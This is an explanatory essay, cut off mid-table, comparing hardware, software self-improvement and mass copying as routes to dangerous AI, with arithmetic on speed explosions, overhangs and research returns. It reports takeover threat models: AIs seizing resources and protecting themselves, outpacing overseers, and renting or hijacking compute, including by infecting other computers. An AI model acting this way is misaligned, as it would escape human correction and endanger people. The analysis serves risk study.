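# Three Routes to Dangerous AI: Hardware, Software Self-Improvement and Many Digital Copies

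## What are the three routes, and where does the comparison come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful enough to threaten civilisation by at least three routes. It could run on better hardware, which would let it think faster or on a larger scale. It could improve its own software. Or it could run as many copies at once.

Suppose a company owns an AI that does the work of one competent engineer at an engineer's pace. On the hardware route, the company moves the unchanged program to a machine a hundred times as fast, and the AI finishes a year's work in under four days. On the software self-improvement route, the company keeps the old machine and has the AI work on the code that produced it. The AI may find a way to get the same ability from half the computing power, and its successor, a slightly better programmer, may find the next saving sooner. On the digital copies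 route, the company leaves the program as it is, rents a million more machines of the old kind and runs a copy on each. It then has a million more engineers, none of them cleverer or quicker than the original.

### Weights, copies and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls the strength of each connection a *weight*. During *training*, an algorithm feeds the network very large amounts of data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The resulting long list of numbers makes up the model. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called *inference*.

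A *copy*, or instance, is one running process of a model. Many copies can share the same weights, so a developer pays for training once and then only for the machines that run the copies. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while running one more copy needs only some spare hardware.

*Compute* is the computing power available to train or run AI. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer that doubles its stock of chips and triples the efficiency of its software increases its effective compute sixfold.

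The hardware route can lead to better answers as well as faster ones, even if a model's weights never change. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent models have improved considerably by using more compute during inference to work through intermediate steps before the final answer, with especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### Sotala's four advantages

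*From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010), a short conference paper, compares the three routes. Kaj Sotala was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He observed that people used the word "superintelligence", loosely a general intelligence vastly greater than a human's, without specifying how it would be reached. He wanted to sketch some paths and use them to estimate how worried people ought to be. The worry was that humans find it hard to anticipate and restrain something more intelligent than they are, so he also counted advantages that have little to do with intelligence but would still favour an AI over human decision-makers.

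The first of the four headings in Sotala's list is hardware. An AI on a faster machine could think much faster than people, enormously so by his calculation, and this would matter most in a crisis, when the outcome may depend on quick decisions. It might also hold far more in working memory. Here Sotala relied on psychological findings that general intelligence in humans correlates with brain size, and on theories that link it to working memory. This is weak support for claims about machines, since a correlation within the narrow range of human brains is a poor guide to a system with a thousand times the memory.

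Under self-improvement and architecture, Sotala started from the known flaws in human reasoning. Psychologists explain these flaws either as rules of thumb that no longer suit the modern world or as the best compromise a brain of limited power can manage. On either explanation, an AI could escape them by rewriting its algorithms or adding computing power. Sotala also thought an AI's thinking might become different in kind. A mind that could visualise 10,000 dimensions might have thoughts no human can have, and so find strategies no human would. Each improvement could set off further ones, in a chain reaction that "might or might not" run away. He allowed that the first AIs might have worse limitations than people do.

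An AI's ability to copy itself comes under "other advantages from software". Sotala thought that a copied AI should be compared with a whole society of coordinated agents, and that comparing it with a lone genius understates its abilities.

His last heading, human handicaps, differs from the other three. People tend to reason about unfamiliar minds as if they were human, even when explicitly told not to, and the brain systems they use to understand others overlap with those they use to think about themselves. They would therefore misread an AI with a different architecture. The AI would also misread them at first, but it could build itself dedicated machinery for modelling humans. These handicaps make people worse at responding to a powerful AI, however it got its power, but they don't make the AI more powerful. That is why his list of four advantages yields only three routes.

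Sotala concluded that an AI could become close to impossible for humanity to control. He singled out hardware because better hardware is dangerous in itself and also strengthens the software advantages. For instance, the number of copies an AI can run depends on how much computing power exists and how much each copy needs. The paper explains well how the advantages depend on one another, but it is weak as an estimate of risk because it shows what an AI could gain in principle without saying how likely any of it is.

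### How later writers redrew the list

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the journal version of a technical report from 2013, turned the advantages into events. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. They asked how such a system might take effective control of the world within a few years or less, and they described three ways:

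- **Hardware overhang.** Far more computing power already exists than the new AI needs, so that it can at once run in thousands or millions of copies, possibly at much more than human speed.
- **Speed explosion.** AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and so design the next generation sooner, until they reach physical limits.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI works out how to build a smarter AI, which uses its greater intelligence to build a smarter one still.

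Copying no longer has its own heading here and appears as one of the things that an overhang allows. Sotala and Yampolskiy also described a path with no sudden jump, in which businesses and governments hand over more and more work because machines do it better and more cheaply, until it is no longer practical to take the work back.

In a later blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala answered critics who said that arguments for AI risk depend on a long chain of events, each of which has to happen. He replied that the scenarios are alternatives, so blocking one leaves the others open. The reply is right about what happens once somebody has built a general AI, but it is weaker for the earlier step of building one, which all of his scenarios require.

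In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted kinds of superintelligence by result. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and grows by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. The forms suit different tasks, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually build the others, so all three can achieve the same things in the long run. He also listed ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Like Sotala, he counted copying as a software advantage.

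In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how an AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks might develop into artificial superintelligence (ASI). By their standard, ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They see four pathways, which could run in parallel: scaling up compute, models and data; a shift to a new algorithmic paradigm; the formation of large collectives of AI agents; and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. They point out that only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from.

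| Scheme | Hardware | Software self-improvement | Many copies | Outside the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Hardware advantages | Self-improvement and architecture | Copying, under "other advantages from software" | Human handicaps |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Speed explosion; hardware overhang, if spent on speed | Intelligence explosion | Hardware overhang, if spent on copies | Gradual handover of work |
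| Bostrom | Speed superintelligence | Quality superintelligence | Collective superintelligence | None, though each form can arise by several routes |
| Genewein and colleagues | Scaling of compute | Recursive improvement | Collectives of agents | Scaling of data; new paradigms that humans discover |

The fit is loose in several places. Bostrom's forms are end results, and each can be reached in more than one way. More efficient software, for example, would also make an AI faster. Recursive improvement, as Genewein and colleagues define it, includes better chip designs, better training data and a better division of labour among agents, so it overlaps with both neighbouring columns. Their collectives range from copies of a single agent to markets of varied specialists that trade with one another. A new paradigm counts as software self-improvement only if AI helped find it.

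The three routes differ in what changes: the machine, the program, or the number of programs running. Dividing them this way lets us study the effect of each one while holding the other two fixed.

### From capability to harm

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a *catastrophic risk* as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. An *existential risk* is one that threatens human extinction. To do harm on either scale, a capable AI must also work towards something that conflicts with human interests and have the means to act.

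The conflict can come from people, since whoever controls a powerful AI could use it to develop weapons, plan military operations or seize political power. It can also come from the AI, even if the AI is not hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy rely on computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach and an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal. An AI that is indifferent to people will do this at their expense. The designers' good intentions may not help much, because nobody has managed to write down human values precisely. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains until they wanted only things that are easy to supply.

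Sotala and Yampolskiy report an objection from Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of AI. He argues that the most intelligent people have not consistently ended up with the most authority, and that an AGI would have no particular motive to act against humans. The historical point seems weak when applied to machines, since it compares people who differ from one another only a little. The point about motive is stronger, because Omohundro's argument applies to systems that pursue their goals efficiently and with foresight, and we cannot tell from the argument alone whether training produces such systems.

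As for means, weights that are harmless on an isolated test machine can be dangerous with a bank account and access to a power company's network. Even a modest program can do a lot of damage with the right access. In the "flash crash" of 2010, rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. The programs had no general intelligence and no intention of harming anyone, but they could place orders faster than a supervisor could step in.

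*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's *capabilities*, which are what it can do under ideal conditions, from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do in real use. Researchers have no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, or on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. The playbook therefore recommends looking at the *deployment context*, meaning what people use the system for and what it is connected to. The three routes mostly concern capability, but copying also gives an AI more means to act, because a million copies may come with a million sets of accounts and permissions.

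### Amdahl's law

The same arithmetic applies to all three routes. It covers jobs in which only part of the work can go faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967, in an argument about the limits of parallel computers.

Say that a job takes one unit of time. A share p of it can run s times as fast, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

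1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p = 0.9, running that 90% of the job ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and running it a hundred times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast. However large s gets, the whole job can't become more than 10 times as fast, because the unchanged part still takes a tenth of the original time.

The law also implies large speedups once the share of work left unautomated becomes small. Sotala and Yampolskiy use this to warn of a false sense of security in AI development. Halving the human share of the work at most doubles the speed, which looks manageable. They then say that going from 50% human work to 1% could make development ninety-nine times faster. The correct figure is fifty if the automated part takes no time, because the human part shrinks from a half to a hundredth of the original work. A factor of about a hundred is right only by comparison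 with a project in which humans do everything. The warning still holds, because a fiftyfold speedup would be a drastic change after a long period in which automation seemed to do little.

Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed, but people with more computing power often take on bigger jobs. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that in many problems the part that splits up easily grows with the amount of data, while the rest stays constant. Suppose a job has one hour of work that must happen in sequence and nine hours that many machines can share. Adding machines can make it at most ten times faster. With ten times the data, the shared work grows to ninety hours and the sequential work stays at one. The maximum speedup then rises to 91 times, though the original job still takes at least an hour.

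The slow part depends on the route. A faster AI still has to wait for the outside world. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers must run experiments and wait for the results, and that chip manufacturing can't be sped up without limit. For copies, the slow part includes any work that can't be divided among them. The reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

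## How can faster and more plentiful hardware make an AI dangerous?

Better hardware can strengthen an AI in three ways. A faster machine lets the same program do the same thinking in less time. A machine with more memory and more processors can run a larger model, which may solve problems a smaller one can't. And when there is a hardware overhang, whoever controls a new AI can use the surplus computing power immediately. All three count as "more compute", but they have different limits.

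### Twenty-five years of thought in eight seconds

In his paper, Sotala imagined that researchers might simulate a human brain in full biological detail, learn its principles from the simulation, and then write a much more efficient program that did the same job. On the hardware built for the simulation, that program might do 25 years of thinking in about eight seconds.

Sotala doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Twenty-five years is about 790 million seconds, so fitting them into eight seconds takes a speed-up of about 10^8. He estimated that the brain performs 10^11 operations a second. Multiplying that by 10^8 gives 10^19, which is near the bottom of the range he quotes for simulating a brain in detail (10^18 to 10^25). He expected that much computing power to cost $1 million at some date between 2019 and 2044.

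The figure of 10^11 is the weak point. Sotala took it from the roboticist Hans Moravec, but Sotala and Yampolskiy later gave Moravec's estimate as 10^14, so one of the two is presumably a mistake. They also cite an estimate of 10^17 from Bostrom. The low figure is hard to believe because Sotala also wrote that the best personal computers of the time could reach 10^11 operations a second, which would mean they already matched the brain.

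A newer estimate comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They reckon that everything a human learns takes about 10^24 operations. Spread over 25 years, that is roughly 10^15 a second. The eight seconds change a good deal depending on which estimate we use:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Speed-up on a machine of 10^19 | Time for 25 years of thought |
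|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Sotala gives it | 10^11 | 100,000,000 | 8 seconds |
| Moravec, as Sotala and Yampolskiy give it | 10^14 | 100,000 | About 2 hours |
| Davidson and colleagues, spread over 25 years | About 10^15 | About 10,000 | About a day |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | 100 | 3 months |

The longest estimate is a million times the shortest. But even by the longest, an AI would do a century of thinking in a year, so Sotala's broad claim still holds after the correction.

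The calculation assumes a program that uses its operations as well as the brain does. Researchers lacked such a program, and the calculation doesn't establish whether anyone will have one. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the fastest supercomputer in November 2012 managed 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times the higher of the two Moravec figures, but it had nothing like a brain's general ability to learn. They also warn that an estimated brain operation is different from an arithmetical operation on a chip, and that there is no reliable way to convert one into the other.

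Another problem is that dividing 10^19 by 10^11 gives only the number of brains' worth of computing in the machine. That much computing could also run a hundred million minds at ordinary human speed. To get one mind that thinks a hundred million times as fast, all of it has to go into a single train of thought.

### Why more chips don't make one train of thought much faster

Some work can be split among many processors. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of adding a long list of numbers. A single processor has to go through the whole list, but many processors can each add one pair, then half of them can add the resulting sums, and so on, so that a thousand numbers take about ten rounds. Predicting how three stars will move under each other's gravity can't be split up this way, because a computer must know where the stars are at one moment before it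 can work out the next. The longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before is called the *critical path*, and it sets the limit on speedup in Amdahl's law.

A language model writes through a long series of steps that must happen in order. It produces one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For each token, data must also pass through the network's layers in order. Extra chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but they must then exchange their results, and as more chips are added, the exchange soon takes more time than the sharing saves. A company that buys ten times as many chips can therefore hold about ten times as many conversations at once, but it can't make each one run ten times as fast.

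In 2025 the large commercial models typically wrote between a few dozen and a few hundred tokens a second, and specialised chips were faster. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and people speak two or three words a second, so these models write very roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a person talks. They read much faster than they write, because the whole text is there from the start and the chips can process many parts of it at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. Writing speed is only a loose guide to speed of thought, since a model may write pages of intermediate reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person reaches immediately. If we use it as a guide anyway, today's models are near the bottom row of the table, far below Sotala's hundred million.

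Sotala recognized this difficulty, but argued that general intelligence must split up well because the brain is itself highly parallel. This is partly right. Neurons are slow, so whatever the brain does in one second must take only a short chain of steps, each involving a huge number of cells. A machine could run through that chain very fast. That doesn't mean it could start the tenth step of a proof before finishing the ninth, and 25 years of thought contain a great many steps that must be done in order.

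Faster components would help, and they are physically possible. Sandberg estimates that computers made of ordinary matter could switch about 100,000 times faster than present ones do. Beyond about 10^15 switches a second, the energy involved would start to break the chemical bonds that hold the machine together.

Distance is a stricter limit. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and a signal in optical fibre travels at about 70% of that speed, so it takes about 1.4 millionths of a second to cross a data centre 300 metres long. To a mind running a hundred million times as fast as ours, each message from the other end of the building would seem to take more than two minutes. A very fast mind therefore has to be physically small, which makes it harder to give it more chips and memory.

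### What speed is worth

A hundredfold speed advantage is enough to cause trouble, because the AI gets the equivalent of a hundred days to plan while its overseers take one day to decide. Sandberg argues that control fails when a system changes faster than its supervisors can notice, decide and act. He compares this to an empire losing its provinces because a rebel governor can raise an army before word reaches the capital and troops come back.

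One remedy is to have another machine do the supervising, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Sandberg objects that a circuit breaker stops only the events its designers thought of, and may give everyone else a false sense of security about other events.

Competition also pushes people to accept the risk. In share trading, delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Sandberg cites claims that a lead of one millisecond was worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Where the fastest firm takes most of the profit, a firm that keeps a human in the loop loses money to one that doesn't, so firms give up control even though none of them wants to.

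But a fast AI is still limited by how quickly information reaches it. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped because a market that rewards speed left no time to check what the message meant. Physical equipment also adds delays. A camera that takes pictures more often catches less light in each one, and a heavy machine responds slowly even if it gets its instructions sooner. Speed is therefore most useful for work that consists of handling existing data, such as trading, programming, breaking into computers or planning.

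### Larger minds

More hardware can also be used for a bigger model or a bigger working memory. Genewein and colleagues list both among the advantages of digital systems over biological ones, and add that existing models already memorise large parts of the internet. A larger mind is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence than a fast one, since it might manage tasks that no human can.

The evidence that size brings intelligence used to be thin. Sotala relied on studies of human brains, but some of the research he cites suggests that people who score higher on general intelligence need fewer neural resources for a given task, which points to better organisation more than to greater size. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post by Sandberg summarising a talk he had given with the researcher Carl Shulman, reviewed the record in AI and found a weak link between hardware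 and performance. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. But although computers had become a billion times as powerful since 1970, and computer science had twenty times as many people, machines had not become anything like a billion times more intelligent.

That verdict is outdated in one respect. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade developers have increased the computing power behind the largest training runs about fourfold every year, and that *scaling laws* have predicted fairly well how much better the resulting models would be. A scaling law is a curve fitted to past models that relates their performance to training compute. The curves eventually flatten, and some simple ones have failed, but they are much better evidence than correlations with skull size.

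Hardware growth alone improves AI slowly, because each large improvement takes far more compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, takes about a thousand times as much effective compute. If hardware alone supplied that increase, growing fourfold a year, each such jump would take about five years. The danger from larger AI models therefore grows in steps that people can see coming, unless better software or a sudden surplus of hardware shortens the wait.

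Genewein and colleagues also report an objection from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Humans take in and give out information very slowly, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to build compact, abstract models of the world in order to think and communicate at all. A machine without this limit may never need to build such models. AI models trained on human writing do seem to learn human abstractions, which weakens the objection, but it is an open question whether those abstractions are enough for discovering new ones.

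### The hardware overhang

Suppose a program with human-level ability needs a machine that costs $1 billion. If someone writes the program in the first year that anyone can afford such a machine, its owner can run one copy. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, compute per dollar has grown by about 50% a year for six decades. At that rate, if the program were written twenty years later, $1 billion would buy about 3,300 times as much computing. The owner could run thousands of copies on the first day, or a much larger version.

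Several writers had predicted human-level AI before about 2060 because they expected cheap processing power within a few decades and the software soon after. Critics doubted that the software would follow so soon, since people can have powerful computers without knowing how to program a mind. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would follow if the critics were right.

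*Why early singularities are softer* argues that how abruptly AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software is holding it back. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and further progress will have to wait for new hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, so there will be plenty of unused computing power when the breakthrough comes. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gentle transition, and pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. The more dangerous case is therefore the one in which AI is far off because nobody knows how to write it.

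In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) agreed with the doubters. He called software the biggest bottleneck and said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If that had remained true for decades while chips improved, the world would have been heading for the abrupt version.

Things have gone more like the gentle case. Developers train each leading model on about the largest cluster of chips they can obtain, then buy more chips to train the next, so there is no stock of much bigger machines sitting idle until a new model appears. The classic overhang argument doesn't describe the present on this point, and I think that is reassuring.

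Smaller overhangs remain, because once training ends, the cluster that trained a model can run a great many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

The surplus also grows with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software together cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least a factor of four every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have fallen even faster, by between five and thirteen times a year since 2023 in the studies they cite, though competition between sellers accounts for part of that. So an ability that only one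 company can afford at first becomes cheap enough for many others within a few years, while the newest abilities stay expensive. This overhang develops after the ability is invented, and everyone can see it growing.

A sudden overhang would now require a sudden gain in efficiency. Davidson and colleagues consider an AI at the level of the best humans that takes 10^29 operations to train, 100,000 times what they estimate for a human. If machines could suddenly learn as efficiently as people, the hardware behind one training run would be enough for 100,000 of them. A single leap of that size looks unlikely, because past gains have come mostly from many small changes, but it remains possible. The more chips the world has, the more training runs such a discovery would make possible.

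Spare hardware helps an AI or its owner only if they can get hold of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, so an AI could spend all its money on one short burst and briefly become far more powerful than it could normally afford to be. It might also steal capacity by infecting other computers. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, but it was a tiny program that any ordinary machine could run. A leading model's weights are far larger, and running the model requires fast chips with fast connections between them, which most hijacked computers lack.

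### The speed explosion

Humans have supplied the hardware so far, but in a speed explosion the AI designs it. Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996.

Say that it takes two years of work to design a computer twice as fast, and that AIs at human level take over the work. After two years they have their faster computer and move onto it. The next two years' worth of work now takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, and the next three. The total is

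2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After n doublings, the AIs run 2^n times as fast, and 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into four years and speed would become infinite, which is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Chalmers says the laws of physics forbid this, but he thinks the process might still make machines far faster than humans before it stopped.

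Manufacturing, a much more ordinary obstacle, gets in the way first, because a design is no use until someone builds the chip. If manufacturing takes six months for every generation, however fast the designers think, the time for n doublings becomes 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) + n/2 years, and the second term grows without limit.

| Doublings | Speed | Years, with instant manufacturing | Years, with a six-month delay each time |
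|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| 10 | About 1,000 | Just under 4 | 9 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Just under 4 | 14 |
| 27 | About 130 million | Just under 4 | 17.5 |

With the delay, the explosion settles into steady growth. The design work soon takes almost no time, so speed doubles every six months, which is how long the factory takes. The AIs reach Sotala's hundred million after more than seventeen years instead of four. That would still be very fast, but people would have years to see it happening.

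The manufacturing delay might also shrink. If each generation of AIs cut it by a tenth, the delays would add up to five years and the finite limit would return, at nine years. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise argue that a rapid speed explosion needs machines to do most of the manufacturing as well as the design. They thought factories might already be that automated by the time human-level AI arrived. But the limit would return only if the delay kept shrinking towards zero, and etching a chip takes some minimum time.

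The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same two years of work, but engineers usually make the easy improvements first. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the AIs' extra speed would cancel the extra difficulty, and every generation would take two calendar years. The calculation also concerns serial speed, which is what extra chips improve least.

### AI that designs and builds chips

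Davidson and colleagues replace the speed explosion with two loops that don't depend on serial speed, and count all the computing the world's chips can do, whether it is used to run faster minds, larger minds or more minds.

In the *chip-technology loop*, AI improves the quality of chips by taking over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips make AI more capable and more plentiful, and that AI then does more chip research. Existing factories can make the improved chips, so the loop needs no robots. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but adopting a new manufacturing technique takes months, and replacing the stock of chips already in use takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues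 suppose that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

In the *chip-production loop*, AI increases the number of chips. Robots mine the materials, then build and run the factories. The additional chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last, because new factories take years to build and robotics has advanced more slowly than the rest of AI.

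A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For chip technology, they cite historical data in which each doubling of total research input accompanied about five doublings of computing per dollar. That figure overstates how much the loop would accelerate, because research input includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would multiply only the thinking. After allowing for this and for approaching physical limits, they estimate a chance of about 65% that the loop accelerates on its own.

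Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the production loop accelerates at about 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output at least keeps pace with input as long as there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots makes acceleration more likely. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough. They also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the chance that either loop accelerates in practice is lower.

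Davidson and colleagues think the loops could improve chip technology about a hundredfold within the current way of making chips, and about a millionfold in total before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. They think chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

Other estimates of the headroom are much larger. Sandberg fitted curves to the history of computing power per dollar, deliberately choosing a shape that levels off, and got a median further increase of a factor of 10^20. This is better evidence of the dangers of curve-fitting than of how far chips can improve. Cheaper manufacturing can lower the price of computing even after energy efficiency stops improving, but the electricity must still be paid for, so it is hard to see how computing per dollar could improve 10^14 times more than computing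 per unit of energy. The physical limits look like the better guide, and they still leave room for several jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

The delays that slowed the speed explosion apply here too. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, limited by the time it takes to build things. It speeds up as AI shortens those times, until computing power doubles in months or less. For the ultimate speed limit, they use fruit flies, whose numbers, and therefore brains, can double in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs. The comparison shows that physical systems can copy complicated computing machinery very quickly, but it leaves open whether a factory ever could.

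### How fast compute is growing, and what could slow it

Neither loop is needed to explain the growth so far, which Genewein and colleagues break down into three parts. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Together these give nearly fourfold annual growth, which matches the growth of the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms multiply this by three or more, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted until the end of the decade, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold.

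Most of the growth in hardware has thus come from spending more money, and that part can't last. If spending started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5 times annually, it would pass $20 trillion in six years, a large fraction of world economic output. Without growth in spending, hardware would grow only about 1.5 times a year, and a thousandfold increase would take seventeen years instead of the five it takes at the present rate.

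Electricity may become the limit sooner. Suppose chips become more energy-efficient at the same rate as they become cheaper, 1.5 times a year. A cluster whose computing power quadruples every year then needs about 2.7 times as much electricity each year. If it started at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, it would need about 7 gigawatts after two years and about 50 after four. Developers can spread the work over several sites, but this doesn't reduce the total demand, and it brings back the problem of distance between chips.

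Supply is also slow to respond, because new chip factories take years to build and the supply chain depends on a few specialised companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Buyers with more money can outbid others for chips immediately, but they can't get a new factory built within months. As long as people build the factories and power stations, the hardware route will be limited by how fast they can build, and the quickest gains will have to come from using existing chips better.

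## Would an AI that improves its own software speed up or run out of gains?

Software changes faster than hardware, because a company can install better programs on chips it already owns. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this argument assumes the step can be repeated.

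An AI that improves its own software would not necessarily speed up. Suppose it makes its successor 10% better at research, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but research ability levels off about 21% above where it began. If the gains instead grow from 10% to 12% to 14%, progress speeds up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets, in added intelligence, from working to improve itself. He thought the return need not fall steeply, because evolution got from apes to humans in a few million years with brains only about four times as large. Evolution is a loose guide to engineering, though, and later writers have tried to measure the return from the record of research.

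### A model of research that feeds on itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed to describe how research effort turns into progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software quality, meaning how much a given amount of computing achieves. Today's level is 1. |
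| dA/dt | The speed at which software quality rises over time, t. |
| E | Effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. |
| λ (lambda) | What extra labour is worth. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. |
| β (beta) | How quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the next 10% improvement is as easy as the last. At β = 1, it takes twice as long once software quality has doubled, unless labour grows. |

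Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises this rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have already been found.

As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate becomes

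c · A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. If λ is larger than β, every improvement in the software raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. The *returns to research effort*, r, are λ divided by β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

There is a more intuitive way to read r. When progress is steady, each doubling of research labour goes with r doublings of software quality. In the automated loop, each doubling of software quality also doubles the labour. With r = 2, one doubling of labour leads to two doublings of software quality, which supply two more doublings of labour, which lead to four of software quality. With r = ½ the same chain shrinks at every step. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

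The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is safe only when better software makes AIs cheaper to run. When it makes each AI more intelligent, the modeller has to decide how many extra researchers that intelligence is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality here too, but acknowledge that this is questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case the model understates the effect of more intelligent AIs. Ord calls the process in the model a "labour explosion" because it multiplies workers but leaves out growth in intelligence.

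### Seventeen months or twelve and a half years

Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Then λ − β = 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the computing needed for training.

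For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounded up to nine doublings, this takes

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then AI would make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks.

Now reverse the sign, so that λ − β = −0.39. This would happen, for instance, if β stayed at 1.01 and λ were 0.62. Each doubling now takes 1.31 times as long as the last, and the same nine doublings take

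4.5 × (1.31^9 − 1) / (1.31 − 1) ≈ 150 months

or about twelve and a half years.

| Doublings | Software quality | Months if λ − β = 0.39 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ − β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
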